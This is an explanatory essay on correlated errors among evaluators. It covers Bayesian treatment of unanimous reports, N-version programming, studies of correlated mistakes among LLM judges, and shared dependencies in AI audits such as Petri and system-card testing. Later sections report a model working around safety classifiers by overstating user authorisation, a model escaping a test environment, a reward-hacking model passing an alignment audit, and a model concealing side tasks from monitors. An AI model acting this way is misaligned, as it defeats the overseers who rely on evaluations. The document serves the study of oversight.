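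When reliable instruments also make random errors, either repeating a test with one instrument or using separate instruments can give stronger evidence. Suppose an instrument has a 0.2 probability of being reliable, and a reliable instrument gives a positive report with probability 0.9 if the hypothesis is true and 0.05 if it is false. If an unreliable instrument gives positive reports 10% of the time whatever the truth is, two positive reports have a likelihood ratio of 20 when they come from one instrument and 8.3 when they come from separate instruments. If it gives them 98% of the time, the ratios are 1.2 for one instrument and 1.5 for separate instruments. Repetition helps when an unreliable instrument rarely gives positive reports, because positive reports are then evidence that the instrument is reliable.

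The assumptions of Claveau or of Osimani and Landes suit a test biased towards favourable reports better than a randomiser that seldom gives such reports. Repeated favourable results from such a test are no evidence that it is reliable.

### When unanimity becomes suspicious

Bovens and Hartmann found that a further positive report can even make a hypothesis less probable when one instrument tests several different predictions of it. Suppose an instrument has a 0.5 probability of being reliable, and if unreliable gives positive reports 90% of the time, whether or not the predicted effect occurs. Each effect occurs with probability 0.4 if the hypothesis is true and 0.02 if it is false, independently of the others. Starting from even odds, one positive report raises the probability of the hypothesis to 59%, but a second report, about another effect, lowers it to 54%. Both effects would seldom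 occur together even if the hypothesis were true, so two positive reports suggest that the instrument is unreliable.

Repeated agreement can also become suspicious. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, imagine a Roman pot that came from either Britain or Italy with equal probability. A test for a trace element in British clay gives the wrong answer 30% of the time. But 1% of pots come from workshops that added the element during manufacture, and these test positive 90% of the time wherever they were made. The probability that the pot is British rises to about 95% after five positive results in a row, then falls to about 62% after twenty. An ordinary British pot should have produced some negative results by then, so their absence suggests contamination.

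As the series grows, the probability falls towards 50%, because contaminated pots are equally likely to come from either country. If 80% of them were British, the probability would settle at 80%. If the test still worked slightly on contaminated pots, the probability would fall and then rise again once there were enough results for even a poor test to be informative.

Gunn and colleagues apply the same reasoning to identity parades, in which witnesses try to pick out a criminal from a line of people. Using figures from an experiment, they assume that a witness identifies a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. In a biased parade, perhaps one where the suspect stands out, each witness picks the suspect 90% of the time, whether guilty or innocent. If 1% of parades are biased and the suspect is initially as likely to be guilty as innocent, no number of unanimous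 identifications can make guilt 95% certain. Even if only one parade in 10,000 is biased, ten unanimous identifications are weaker evidence than three.

The same thing can happen when several evaluators test an AI model. Suppose that, as before, each reports favourably with probability 0.9 if the model is sound and 0.3 if it is faulty, and that a shared failure has probability 0.1. If the reports are otherwise independent, n favourable reports have the likelihood ratio

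(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9ⁿ) / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3ⁿ).

| Favourable reports, with none unfavourable | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a sound model, starting from 50% | Probability of a shared failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 71% | 16% |
| 2 | 4.6 | 82% | 20% |
| 4 | 6.4 | 87% | 25% |
| 10 | 4.1 | 81% | 39% |
| 20 | 2.1 | 68% | 65% |

The ratio peaks at four reports. As in the earlier example of a shared dataset, further reports barely reduce the probability that a faulty model passes every test, but they continue to reduce the probability that a sound model does. A sound model passes twenty working tests in a row only 12% of the time. If each evaluator's test instead had a separate 0.1 probability of not working, ten favourable reports would have a ratio of about 8,100.

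In the earlier formula for a shared failure, the ratio levelled off without falling, because sound models always passed. One of Gunn and colleagues' examples has the same form. The Rabin–Miller test, which cryptographers use to check whether a number is prime, never rejects a prime and accepts any other number at most a quarter of the time. In theory, 64 repetitions reduce the probability of a false acceptance to at most 2⁻¹²⁸. But an error in the computer's memory could change the program so that it accepts everything. Gunn and colleagues put the probability of this at about 2.6 × 10⁻¹³ after a month without a restart. Beyond about 21 repetitions, further ones therefore make almost no difference, and error-correcting memory would help far more.

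When unanimity is suspicious, a dissenting report can strengthen the case for the majority's conclusion. If nine of the ten reports on the AI model are favourable, the likelihood ratio is about 2,800, compared with 4.1 if all ten are. The unfavourable report is evidence against the model, but it also rules out a failure that would have made every report favourable.

Under ancient Jewish law, the Sanhedrin, which had 23 judges for ordinary capital cases, could not impose a death sentence if all of them voted to convict. The Talmud's reason is that sentencing had to wait until the next day in the hope of finding new arguments for the defence. Gunn and colleagues show that the rule also makes statistical sense if some trials are biased against the defendant, though they accept that judges who discussed the case would not have voted independently.

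The benefit of dissent is smaller if the shared failure sometimes lets an unfavourable report through. If the failure makes each report favourable with probability 0.98 instead of 1, nine favourable reports and one unfavourable one have a ratio of about 22. That is far below 2,800, but still more than four times the ratio for ten favourable reports.

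## How often separately built evaluators make the same errors

Software engineers were studying shared errors long before anyone used AI models as graders. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, the versions run side by side, and the system acts on the majority output. Airbus used two separately written programs to control the slats and flaps of the A310, and Swedish railways used two for signals around Gothenburg. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) dates the idea to 1978 and notes that people have returned to it now that AI has made extra versions cheap to write.

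The case for the method depends on separately written programs failing independently. If three versions each fail on one input in a thousand, and their failures are independent, two or more will fail together on about three inputs in a million.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

The best-known test of this assumption is Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment, reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from simulated radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The researchers told the students not to discuss the project with each other, and accepted each program only after it had passed its own set of 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 on a million further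 tests and compared the results with those of another program they had good reason to trust.

The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. If they had failed independently at the observed rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 of the million tests, but this happened on 1,255. The excess was far greater for larger groups. Three or more programs failed together on 704 tests, when less than one would be expected if failures were independent, and eight failed together on two tests. One Virginia program failed on 71 tests, and two Irvine programs failed on all 71.

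Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic but can differ when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one programmer also tried to check whether three points lie on a straight line by looking at the angle between them, but remembered only one of the two angles (0 and 180 degrees) that indicate a straight line. About half of all the faults appeared in two or more programs.

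Knight and Leveson suggest several explanations for shared errors. Some parts of a problem may be harder than others. People may also share misconceptions. Or compilers and testing may catch the unusual mistakes, leaving mostly the common ones. The last possibility would also matter for AI graders, because a developer who corrects a grader's obvious errors may leave the errors that every grader makes.

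The programs were short, most of the programmers had little professional experience, and all of them worked on the same problem. Knight and Leveson concluded only that extra versions may improve reliability less than they would if the versions failed independently, not that extra versions are useless. Supporters of the method criticised the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of making inaccurate statements about it.

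### Why separate work does not make failures independent

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained how programs written by people who had no contact with each other could fail on the same inputs. In their model, a large population of programmers could each write the program, and d is the proportion of them whose program would fail on a given input. Later researchers call d the input's difficulty.

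Now pick two programmers at random. On an input of difficulty d, both programs fail with probability d², because the two people work separately. Over all inputs, the probability that both fail is therefore the average of d², written E[d²]. The variance of d is the average squared distance of d from its mean:

Var(d) = E[(d − E[d])²] = E[d²] − E[d]².

Rearranging gives

E[d²] = E[d]² + Var(d).

E[d] is the failure rate of a single program, so two programs would fail together at a rate of E[d]² if their failures were independent. The true rate is higher by Var(d), which is zero only if every input is equally difficult. Eckhardt and Lee point out that a low failure rate is therefore not evidence of independence.

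Suppose that 95% of inputs are easy, with a difficulty d of 0.01, and 5% are hard, with a difficulty of 0.5. A single program fails on 3.45% of inputs. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together on 0.12% of inputs, but they do so on 1.26%, about ten times as often. The covariance between the two failures is Var(d), so the error correlation is Var(d) divided by E[d] × (1 − E[d]), which is 0.34 here. The varying miss rate in the earlier example of ten tests has the same structure.

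The result is an average over pairs of programs. A particular pair may fail on entirely different inputs, but nobody can count on getting one that does.

Eckhardt and Lee also calculated the size of this effect for a plausible but invented distribution of difficulty, in which a single program fails twice in 10,000 runs. A majority vote of five versions would fail about 100 times less often than one version, and it would take 17 versions to get the failure rate below one in a billion. If the versions failed independently, five would be enough to reach that rate, and they would fail more than 100,000 times less often than one. If more than half of programmers would get an input wrong, adding versions makes the majority more likely to fail on it, just as adding voters does when most voters are wrong about a problem.

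In this theory, calling an input "difficult" means only that many programmers fail on it. The input may demand careful reasoning, or it may trigger a misconception that most programmers share.

### Nine AI judges

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, published in May 2026, measured the same kind of dependence among nine AI judges from seven developers: two each from OpenAI and Meta, and one each from Anthropic, Google, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek. In the main task, a judge read two sentences and said whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each item, and their most common answer counted as correct.

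The judges were wrong on 28% to 36% of the 1,000 items. The correlation between two judges' errors averaged 0.391 and ranged from 0.161 to 0.603. By the formula for the effective number of votes, the nine judges counted as 2.18 independent ones. Adding judges with the same average correlation could not raise that number above 2.6.

The study repeated the test on two more sets of 1,000 items, one with the same task but different sentences, and one where the evaluators chose the more plausible of two explanations. It also tested them on a collection called RewardBench, where they chose the better of two answers from an AI model.

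| Task | Mean error correlation | Effective number | Majority right | Best single judge right | Majority right if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 0.391 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 0.354 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Explanations (AlphaNLI) | 0.328 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Better answer (RewardBench) | 0.440 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

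A majority vote of nine judges did no better than the best single judge on the first task and did worse on the other three. The comparison is a little unfair because nobody could have known in advance which judge was best.

Unanimous verdicts were also less reliable than independent judges would have made them. All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 of the first 1,000 items, and they were right on 290 of those (90.9%). The unanimous answer was wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if the judges had been independent. The odds that a unanimous verdict was right were 10 to 1, compared with about 2 to 1 for a single judge's verdict.

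Changing the wording of the prompt, the order of the labels or the randomness of the judges' answers barely changed the effective number. Asking the judges to reason step by step before answering raised the correlation to 0.456, and the majority's accuracy fell to 69.2%.

In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) tested a much larger panel of 32 judges on the three tasks that had human labels. Counting each answer as right or wrong, they found effective numbers of 1.97, 2.23 and 2.00, which imply error correlations between 0.43 and 0.49.

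Li and colleagues also compared the proportion of judges who chose each label with the proportion of people who did. By this measure, the 32 judges were as close to the full human distribution as 2.3 to 3.75 randomly chosen people, depending on the task. Li and colleagues estimate that doubling the panel to 64 would raise these figures by only 0.04 to 0.12. A third measure looked at how varied the judges' departures from the human answers were, and gave 4.2 to 6.5. It is higher because judges can be wrong in many different ways and still be far from the truth on average.

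### Are the questions just hard?

Eckhardt and Lee's theory suggests that these correlations may arise because ambiguous sentences are hard for everyone, even if the judges otherwise err independently.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* tested this by using disagreement among the human labellers as a measure of difficulty. It sorted the items into three groups by this measure and estimated each judge's pattern of errors within each group. It then simulated judges who had the same patterns but voted independently, which gave the predicted 94% in the table. Shared difficulty explained only 6.8% of the gap between the predicted and actual accuracy, or 13.5% with ten groups instead of three.

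A second check shuffled each judge's errors among items of similar difficulty, and the correlation fell from 0.391 to 0.060. If difficulty fully explained the correlation, the shuffling would have left it roughly unchanged.

These checks rule out the kind of difficulty that makes people disagree, but they cannot rule out difficulty in Eckhardt and Lee's sense, because an item that people find easy may still mislead most AI models. For example, in about half of the errors on the 51 items that all nine judges got wrong, the judges reported a contradiction where there was none, which looks like a shared misconception.

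If the most common human answer to an item is wrong or arbitrary, good judges will all seem to make an error together, which inflates the correlation. This probably accounts for some of the effect, since 36 of those 51 items came from the third on which people were most divided. But on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the effective number was still only 2.67.

The study also estimates that panels of people have an effective number between 4.0 and 5.8, roughly twice that of the AI judges. It simulated these panels by drawing ten labels at random for each item from the hundred available, treating the labellers as interchangeable. The simulated people err independently on any given item, so their errors are correlated only because some items are harder than others. The estimate is a reasonable guide to a crowd in which different people label different items, but it leaves out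 any habits that ten particular people might share if they labelled everything.

### Accuracy and developer

Two large studies from 2025 examined which models make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) collected answers to multiple-choice questions from 349 models on one public leaderboard and 71 on another. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong answer on the questions both got wrong. On the smaller leaderboard this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if models chose among the wrong answers at random. On the larger one, where most questions had ten options, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

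Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so even two students who had never met would agree on wrong answers more often than chance. Differences between pairs of models are therefore more informative than a comparison with random choice. On the smaller leaderboard, the regression by Kim and colleagues predicts that two models of average accuracy from different companies will agree on 60% of their joint errors. If both are one standard deviation more accurate than average, it predicts 74%. Coming from the same company adds only about two percentage points. On the larger leaderboard, higher accuracy adds about five points, a shared company nearly seven, and a shared architecture nearly eight.

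Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a different measure and reached a similar result. Two accurate models agree often simply because both are right, so their measure subtracts the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy:

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

It also takes into account the probability each model gives to each answer. Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in the same group. Mistakes were more similar in the more accurate groups.

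Part of this trend may come from questions whose official answer is wrong. Good models would rightly agree with each other on these questions, which could make up a growing share of the remaining errors as models improve. Goel and colleagues leave the cause of the trend open. They found only slightly more similarity on harder questions, so difficulty is an unlikely explanation, but wrong official answers could still contribute.

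Agreement between more accurate judges can be stronger evidence even when their errors are more correlated. Suppose two judges each pass 30% of faulty models and their errors have a correlation of 0.3. Both pass a faulty model with probability 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.153. For two better judges, with a false-pass rate of 10% and a correlation of 0.5, the probability is 0.055. If sound models always pass, two passes from the better judges have a likelihood ratio of 18 in favor of the model being sound, compared with 6.5 for the other pair. If the errors were independent, the ratios would be 100 and 11, so ignoring the correlation overstates the evidence more for the better judges.

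In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, choosing judges from different developers did little to make their errors more independent. The two OpenAI judges had an error correlation of about 0.44, as did the two Meta judges, compared with an average of 0.39 for pairs from different developers. The three most correlated pairs all combined judges from different developers, and the highest correlation, 0.60, was between Anthropic's and Google's models. Keeping only the best judge from each developer left seven judges with an effective number of 1.93, lower than the average of 2.09 for groups of seven.

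Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why different developers may offer so little protection. They tested pairs formed from 15 models in five families on whether both would accept the same false claim. If two models accept false claims with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation r, both accept a false claim with probability

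p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)).

Pairing models from different families mainly changes r, so the first term stays about the same. Gorbett and colleagues read each model's judgment with a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity. With one type of probe, mixing families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but joint acceptance of false claims fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but joint acceptance rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%, because some of the models that appeared only in mixed pairs were less accurate. Joint acceptance ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so it depends far more on how accurate the two models are and how their errors happen to overlap than on whether they come from different families.

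A judge's similarity to the model it is judging can also bias its scores. Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark other models' answers without seeing the correct ones. The judges gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after accounting for those models' accuracy. One of Alibaba's Qwen models marked a smaller Qwen model as 71% correct and a larger Llama model from Meta as 67% correct. On the multiple-choice version, the Llama model was more accurate, scoring 51% to the smaller Qwen model's 41%. Kim and colleagues found a similar effect when they used one model's answers as the answer key. This overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same developer, because a wrong answer that matched the key counted as correct.

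### Better panels and better voting

*Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) provides part of the case for mixed panels. Across six datasets, a panel of smaller models from different families outperformed a single large judge, at less than a seventh of the cost, and showed less bias towards its own members' answers. This is compatible with the results for the nine judges, because a panel can beat a judge chosen in advance and still lose to whichever judge turns out to be best. The panel does outperform a typical judge, but by much less than it would if its members' votes were independent.

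Removing any one of six judges from the nine-judge panel made its majority vote on the first task more accurate. Removing Google's model helped most, adding 1.3 percentage points, although that model was about as accurate as the average judge. Its errors were so similar to those of the Anthropic and OpenAI models that together they could outvote judges who were right.

Li and colleagues searched for better panels by starting with the five or seven most accurate of their 32 judges and trying replacements for one or two members. In every case they found a replacement that increased both the panel's accuracy, by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points, and the variety of its errors, by 25% to 56%. The judges they removed were among the six most accurate, and those they added ranked fifteenth or lower. They chose and scored the panels on the same items, so the gains might be smaller on new ones. Choosing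 a panel this way also requires a set of cases with known answers.

Another possible remedy is to keep the panel and count its votes differently. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* tested three ways of doing this. One, weighting each judge by its accuracy, raised the majority's accuracy on the first task from 72.0% to 72.2%. Another, the Dawid–Skene method, which estimates each judge's error rates from the pattern of votes alone, lowered it to 70.7%. That method assumes that judges' errors are independent given the correct answer, so it can treat shared errors as evidence of competence. It did better on the explanations task, where it closed about a tenth of the gap between the panel's actual accuracy and the accuracy predicted for independent judges.

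The third method gives less weight to judges whose errors correlate with other judges' errors. It closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but reduced accuracy from 88.7% to 86.2% on the explanations task. Both this method and weighting by accuracy need correct answers to set the weights.

CARE, a more ambitious approach, tries to model the confounders directly. These are common causes other than quality that affect several judges' scores, such as a liking for long answers. CARE's developers report that it reduces aggregation error by up to 25%, according to *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. The paper did not test CARE but argues that it would face the same limit, because judges from the same developer are hardly more correlated than judges from different ones. That argument is weak, because judges from different developers can share a confounder. There is a better reason to doubt that such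 methods can remove every shared error.

### Why disagreement cannot reveal a shared error

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) models each judge's score as the answer's true quality plus that judge's error. Suppose three judges give an answer 8, 8 and 7 out of 10. Its true quality might be 8, with errors of 0, 0 and −1, or 3, with errors of 5, 5 and 4. The scores, and therefore the disagreement between the judges, are the same in both cases.

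Adding any amount h to an answer's true quality and subtracting h from every judge's error on that answer leaves all the scores unchanged, and h can differ from answer to answer. So without further assumptions about how errors behave, no calculation that uses only the scores can distinguish real quality from an error that all the judges share equally.

Disagreement reveals errors that affect some judges more than others. If six judges overrate long answers and three do not, the gap between the two groups' scores will grow with length, and a method such as CARE could in principle detect and correct the bias. If all nine overrate long answers equally, the bias will not be detectable from their scores.

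Shared errors become more harmful when someone selects answers by their scores. Suppose a developer generates K answers and keeps the one with the highest average score from the judges. Let s be the standard deviation of the error in that average. Afrin and Shihab show that, if very large errors are rare enough, the expected score of the chosen answer exceeds its true quality by at most s × √(2 ln K), apart from any constant bias. For 100 answers this is about 3s. Nine independent judges would reduce s to a third of its one-judge value, but nine judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.391 reduce it only to about two thirds.

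Detecting an error that all the judges share requires information from outside the panel, such as human labels or a program that verifies the answer. This reference may have errors too. If it overrates an answer by two points, every judge will appear to have underrated that answer by two points, so a noisy reference makes judges look more correlated than they are. Afrin and Shihab address this by using two references whose errors are unrelated. They compute the judges' apparent errors against each reference and take the covariance between the two sets, which cancels out the references' noise. They recommend references of different kinds, because two similar language models might share errors too.

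Logic can sometimes supply the outside information. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of claims of which exactly one was true, such as "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and the same sentence with "larger". If two models each accept both claims, they must share an error, even if nobody knows which claim is false. On three of the datasets, after an adjustment for the models' tendency to say yes, between 8% and 37% of the claims that a typical pair of models jointly accepted were false. Contradictions alone were enough to show that at least 2% to 11% of those claims were false.

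The check misses models that are consistently wrong, because two models that both accept the false claim and reject the true one are as consistent as two models that are right. Gorbett and colleagues trained the probes on both claims in each pair and found that they contradicted themselves less often than the models' own answers did, so the check exposed fewer of the probes' shared errors.

They also trained a detector to identify shared errors from both models' internal activity. Given one shared error and one correct agreement, it ranked the shared error as more suspicious 82% of the time on familiar datasets, but only 64% to 66% of the time on new ones. Guessing would score 50%. The detector worked as well with one model's activity as with both.

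### From language tasks to behaviour

Most of these measurements come from short questions with an agreed answer. But a grader of an AI model's behaviour may have to read a long transcript and decide whether the model deceived someone or exceeded its instructions. The closest comparison among the studies above is a test by Li and colleagues in which 32 judges decided whether online comments were toxic. The judges' effective number was 1.68, which implies an error correlation of about 0.58, the highest of any task in that study.

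Error correlations can vary a great deal between tasks. Zhang found a correlation of 0.96 among three models that recommended shares each day. It was this high because, more than 95% of the time, all three recommended buying and were then right or wrong together. Graders that pass nearly every transcript would have similarly correlated errors.

Long transcripts could make graders' errors less correlated if the graders overlook different details, or more correlated if they all believe a tested model's false account of its own work. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* covers only classification and preference tasks, and it warns that correlations may differ for open-ended writing and code review.

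An overall error correlation also combines two kinds of mistake, passing faulty models and raising false alarms about sound ones, and graders may share these to different degrees. Among the nine judges, the correlation was 0.48 on contradictory sentence pairs and about 0.34 on neutral pairs. A reader of favourable reports needs to know how often graders pass the same faulty models. To calculate how much evidence several such reports provide, someone would have to measure the correlation on transcripts known to contain misconduct.

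The judges' instructions could be another common cause. All nine judges used the same prompt, and every change to the prompt applied to all of them at once. The results therefore do not show how correlated the judges would be if each had its own instructions. Li and colleagues did change the order of the answer options for one judge at a time. Some of that judge's answers changed, but in 86 of 91 comparisons its errors remained more closely related to the other judges' errors than they would have been if the same number of answers had changed independently.

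## What laboratories and auditors share when they test a model

Besides a grader's instructions, AI evaluators may share a testing program, a contractor or figures that the developer supplied. Public documents from 2025 and 2026 show many of these connections.

### How Petri works

Petri is an open-source program for testing how an AI model behaves in invented situations. Anthropic released it in October 2025 and has used it to help assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. UK AISI has made it a major part of its tests of whether models tend to sabotage AI research.

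Each audit involves three AI models. The target is the model under test, the auditor plays everyone and everything the target deals with, and the judge scores the transcript. An audit begins with a seed, a short description of a situation to explore. One seed in Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the current version, concerns a user in a manic episode and tests for sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. The auditor uses this seed to invent the user, write the target's standing instructions and hold a conversation of up to 30 turns. It also makes up the output of any tools the target tries to use. If the target resists, the auditor can rewind the conversation and try something else.

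The judge then rates the transcript from 1 to 10 on up to 38 built-in dimensions, such as whether the target did something dangerous or seemed aware of being tested, and cites the messages behind each score. A full run uses more than 170 seeds and typically takes a few hours. Users can write their own seeds and dimensions and choose any model as auditor or judge. The program runs on Inspect, a general framework for AI tests that UK AISI created.

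Tests that use different auditors and judges can still have a good deal in common, including their seeds. For Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), two auditors, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, each ran the same 181 seeds on every target. Three judges, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, scored each of the 362 transcripts, which gave 1,086 scores per target. If one seed failed to elicit a faulty model's bad behavior, six of those scores would miss the fault.

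### What shared tools offer, and what they cost

The best argument for a shared tool is that it makes results comparable. If two companies write their own tests and report different rates of deception, nobody can tell whether the models differ or the tests do. Anthropic cautions that Petri's absolute scores mean little, because they depend on how many seeds give a model the chance to misbehave, which is largely arbitrary. But running the same seeds on two models can show that one behaves worse than the other. In the January 2026 results, Grok 4 deceived users more than the other models did, while Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 came out best.

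An open tool also lets outsiders repeat an audit, read the transcripts and try a different judge. If they find a mistake, one correction helps everyone who updates the tool. An institute that built everything itself would gain independence, but it might make basic mistakes that users of Petri have already fixed.

Anthropic has since handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that works on AI evaluation. Anthropic argues that keeping the tool independent of any AI laboratory will help others see its results as neutral and credible. The transfer addresses the worry that a developer could shape a test to suit its own models, but an honest mistake in the seeds or the rubric would still affect every user. Meridian Labs now develops Petri with UK AISI's red team, a group that probes AI systems for weaknesses, so a developer, a nonprofit and a government tester have all worked on the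 same program.

How much independence evaluators lose by using Petri depends on what they change. The sample commands in Meridian Labs' documentation test an OpenAI model with one Claude model as auditor and another as judge. Two teams that copied those commands and ran the built-in seeds would share nearly everything, while two that wrote their own seeds and rubrics and chose different judges would share little more than Petri itself. Readers comparing two Petri reports therefore need to know which seeds, auditor, judge and dimensions each used.

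Publishing the seeds also creates a risk that a developer will train a model on them, deliberately or by accident. The model might then behave well in every audit that uses those seeds without behaving better elsewhere. Keeping the seeds private reduces this risk but makes the audit harder to repeat.

### Who tested Claude Mythos 5.1

The September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 names or describes several outside testers, but most did not examine whether the models behave well. METR (2026) assessed whether Mythos 5.1 could speed up AI research. Three security companies, Trajectory Labs, 10a Labs and Gray Swan, tried to bypass Fable 5.1's safeguards against misuse. The table lists the main contributions.

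| Tester | Subject | Tools and access |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Most evaluations, including the model's own conduct | Its own tests, records of internal use, and the model's internal states |
| METR | Ability to do AI research | Mainly information from Anthropic, plus three tests over 10 business days |
| Three security companies | Resistance to misuse | Thousands of requests, some of them automated, to the version with safeguards |

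The five organisations therefore provide only one set of tests aimed mainly at the model's own conduct, and the developer ran it. Outside testing can still find bad conduct by chance, as it did when a partner saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a weakness in its test environment and read files outside that environment. Anthropic rated the incident low severity.

METR's conclusions also depended heavily on information from Anthropic. The company supplied the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire and made an employee available for an interview. METR then supplemented this material with three tests of its own. In the card, Anthropic describes METR's findings as consistent with its own assessment. The two would probably also be consistent if the benchmark scores contained an error that METR's tests did not reveal. METR received no payment. It drafted the summary, Anthropic could review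 and edit it, and METR approved the final text.

The same arrangement applied to two later models. In its summary for Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) says it did not try to assess whether the model has any particular alignment properties, meaning whether its goals and conduct are what its developers intend. For Mythos 5.2, METR published observations it had made of an early snapshot on 23 September, nearly seven weeks before the model's release. Anthropic also says that outside testers may receive different versions of a model, with or without its harmlessness training. Two reports that name the same model may therefore describe versions that behave differently.

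Outside testers have other roles in other cards. In July, according to Anthropic, UK AISI tested Claude Opus 5's hacking ability in a simulated network. The Mythos 5.2 card includes UK AISI's work in its alignment chapter, as Mowshowitz notes, so that card does have evidence on the model's conduct from a second organization.

### One company's several lines of evidence

Anthropic's automated audit and its monitoring of internal use provide different kinds of evidence about Mythos 5.1. The audit puts the model in invented situations, while the monitoring covers real work, where there is no test to recognise. On the audit, Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than Opus 5 overall and better than Mythos 5. In fewer than 0.01% of completions, the monitoring found the model working around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks, sometimes by overstating what a user had authorised. It found no long-running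 deception.

A capable enough model could mislead both methods. Mythos 5.1 is among the best models Anthropic has tested at controlling what appears in its written reasoning and at completing a hidden side task undetected. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

The audit also has gaps that more transcripts would not fill. In the card, Anthropic lists seven potential blind spots, including very long tasks, work involving several agents, impossible tasks, and behaviour that changes with the language of the conversation. The auditor and the judge were both Claude Mythos 5, which is closely related to the model under test. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.1 grades Claude models more favourably than Mythos 5 did, which is a reason to be cautious about using it to judge its successors.

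An Anthropic experiment showed that a faulty model can pass the company's automated alignment assessment. Anthropic trained a version of Opus that had learned to exploit flaws in its training tasks, which is called reward hacking. The model still passed, and its overall score slightly improved. A single case does not give a false-pass rate, but such experiments are the most direct way to measure one.

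Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) gives four reasons to think that severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour is unlikely to have gone unnoticed. They are Anthropic's experience with earlier models, its experiments with training designed to produce misaligned models, the nature of the training it actually used, and the alignment assessment of the new models. The first and last reasons overlap, because much of what Anthropic knows about earlier Claude models comes from earlier alignment assessments. If every generation recognised the tests and behaved better in them, both reasons would be weaker. Anthropic lists as a limitation of the argument that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. Claude reviewed both this argument and the alignment assessment of Mythos 5.1, so neither of these reviews came from outside the model family.

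The company's overall rating became less favourable that summer. Anthropic (2026) had judged the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in Mythos 5 to be "very low", but the card's summary mistakenly listed it as "low" until a correction on 25 June. Anyone who copied the rating from the summary before then would have repeated the error. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic changed the rating itself to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity tests.

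This happened although the new model did better than Mythos 5 on the automated audit. The incidents had given Anthropic a reason to trust its earlier assessment less, and a better score on the same audit could not remove that reason. Three weeks later, the card for Opus 5.5 kept the rating at "low", and Anthropic again referred to the August report for the reasons. Mowshowitz tentatively agreed with the same rating for Mythos 5.2. These verdicts all rest on one argument, updated from model to model, so a weakness in it would affect all of them.

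Outsiders also review the system cards. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compared that card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with cards from OpenAI and Google, to assess how transparent and verifiable they are. The reviewers did not set out to evaluate the models, so a good mark for transparency is not another favourable test result. A review of this kind can still show that a claim lacks support.

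### Testing a competitor's models

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a similar division of labour. Alongside OpenAI's own tests, METR examined how long a task the model could complete, Apollo Research looked for deception, and Pattern Labs (now called Irregular) tested hacking skills. Of the three, only Apollo mainly studied the model's conduct. METR also appears in Anthropic's system cards, so an error in its methods could affect what readers believe about both companies' models.

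In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran some of their own safety tests on the other's public models, and both published their results in August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 behaved as well as or better than its own models, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with misuse. It also found some sycophancy in every model it studied, including the Claude models, with the exception of o3.

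This arrangement removed two common causes. A company can gain commercially from a good report on its own model, but not from a false pass for a competitor's, though it may gain from a false alarm. A developer's own tests can also influence how it trains a model. Researchers fix whatever the tests reveal, until a good score shows mainly that the training has covered those tests. A competitor's private tests cannot have had that effect. Because Anthropic also reported a fault in its own models, commercial interest is a poor explanation for its findings on sycophancy.

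Each company still had to test the other's models through an interface, without access to their training records or internal states. The two companies also drew on similar ideas about what might go wrong. Exchanging models does not help them find a fault that neither has thought to look for, or deal with a model that recognises both sets of tests.

### One vendor's misconfigured tests

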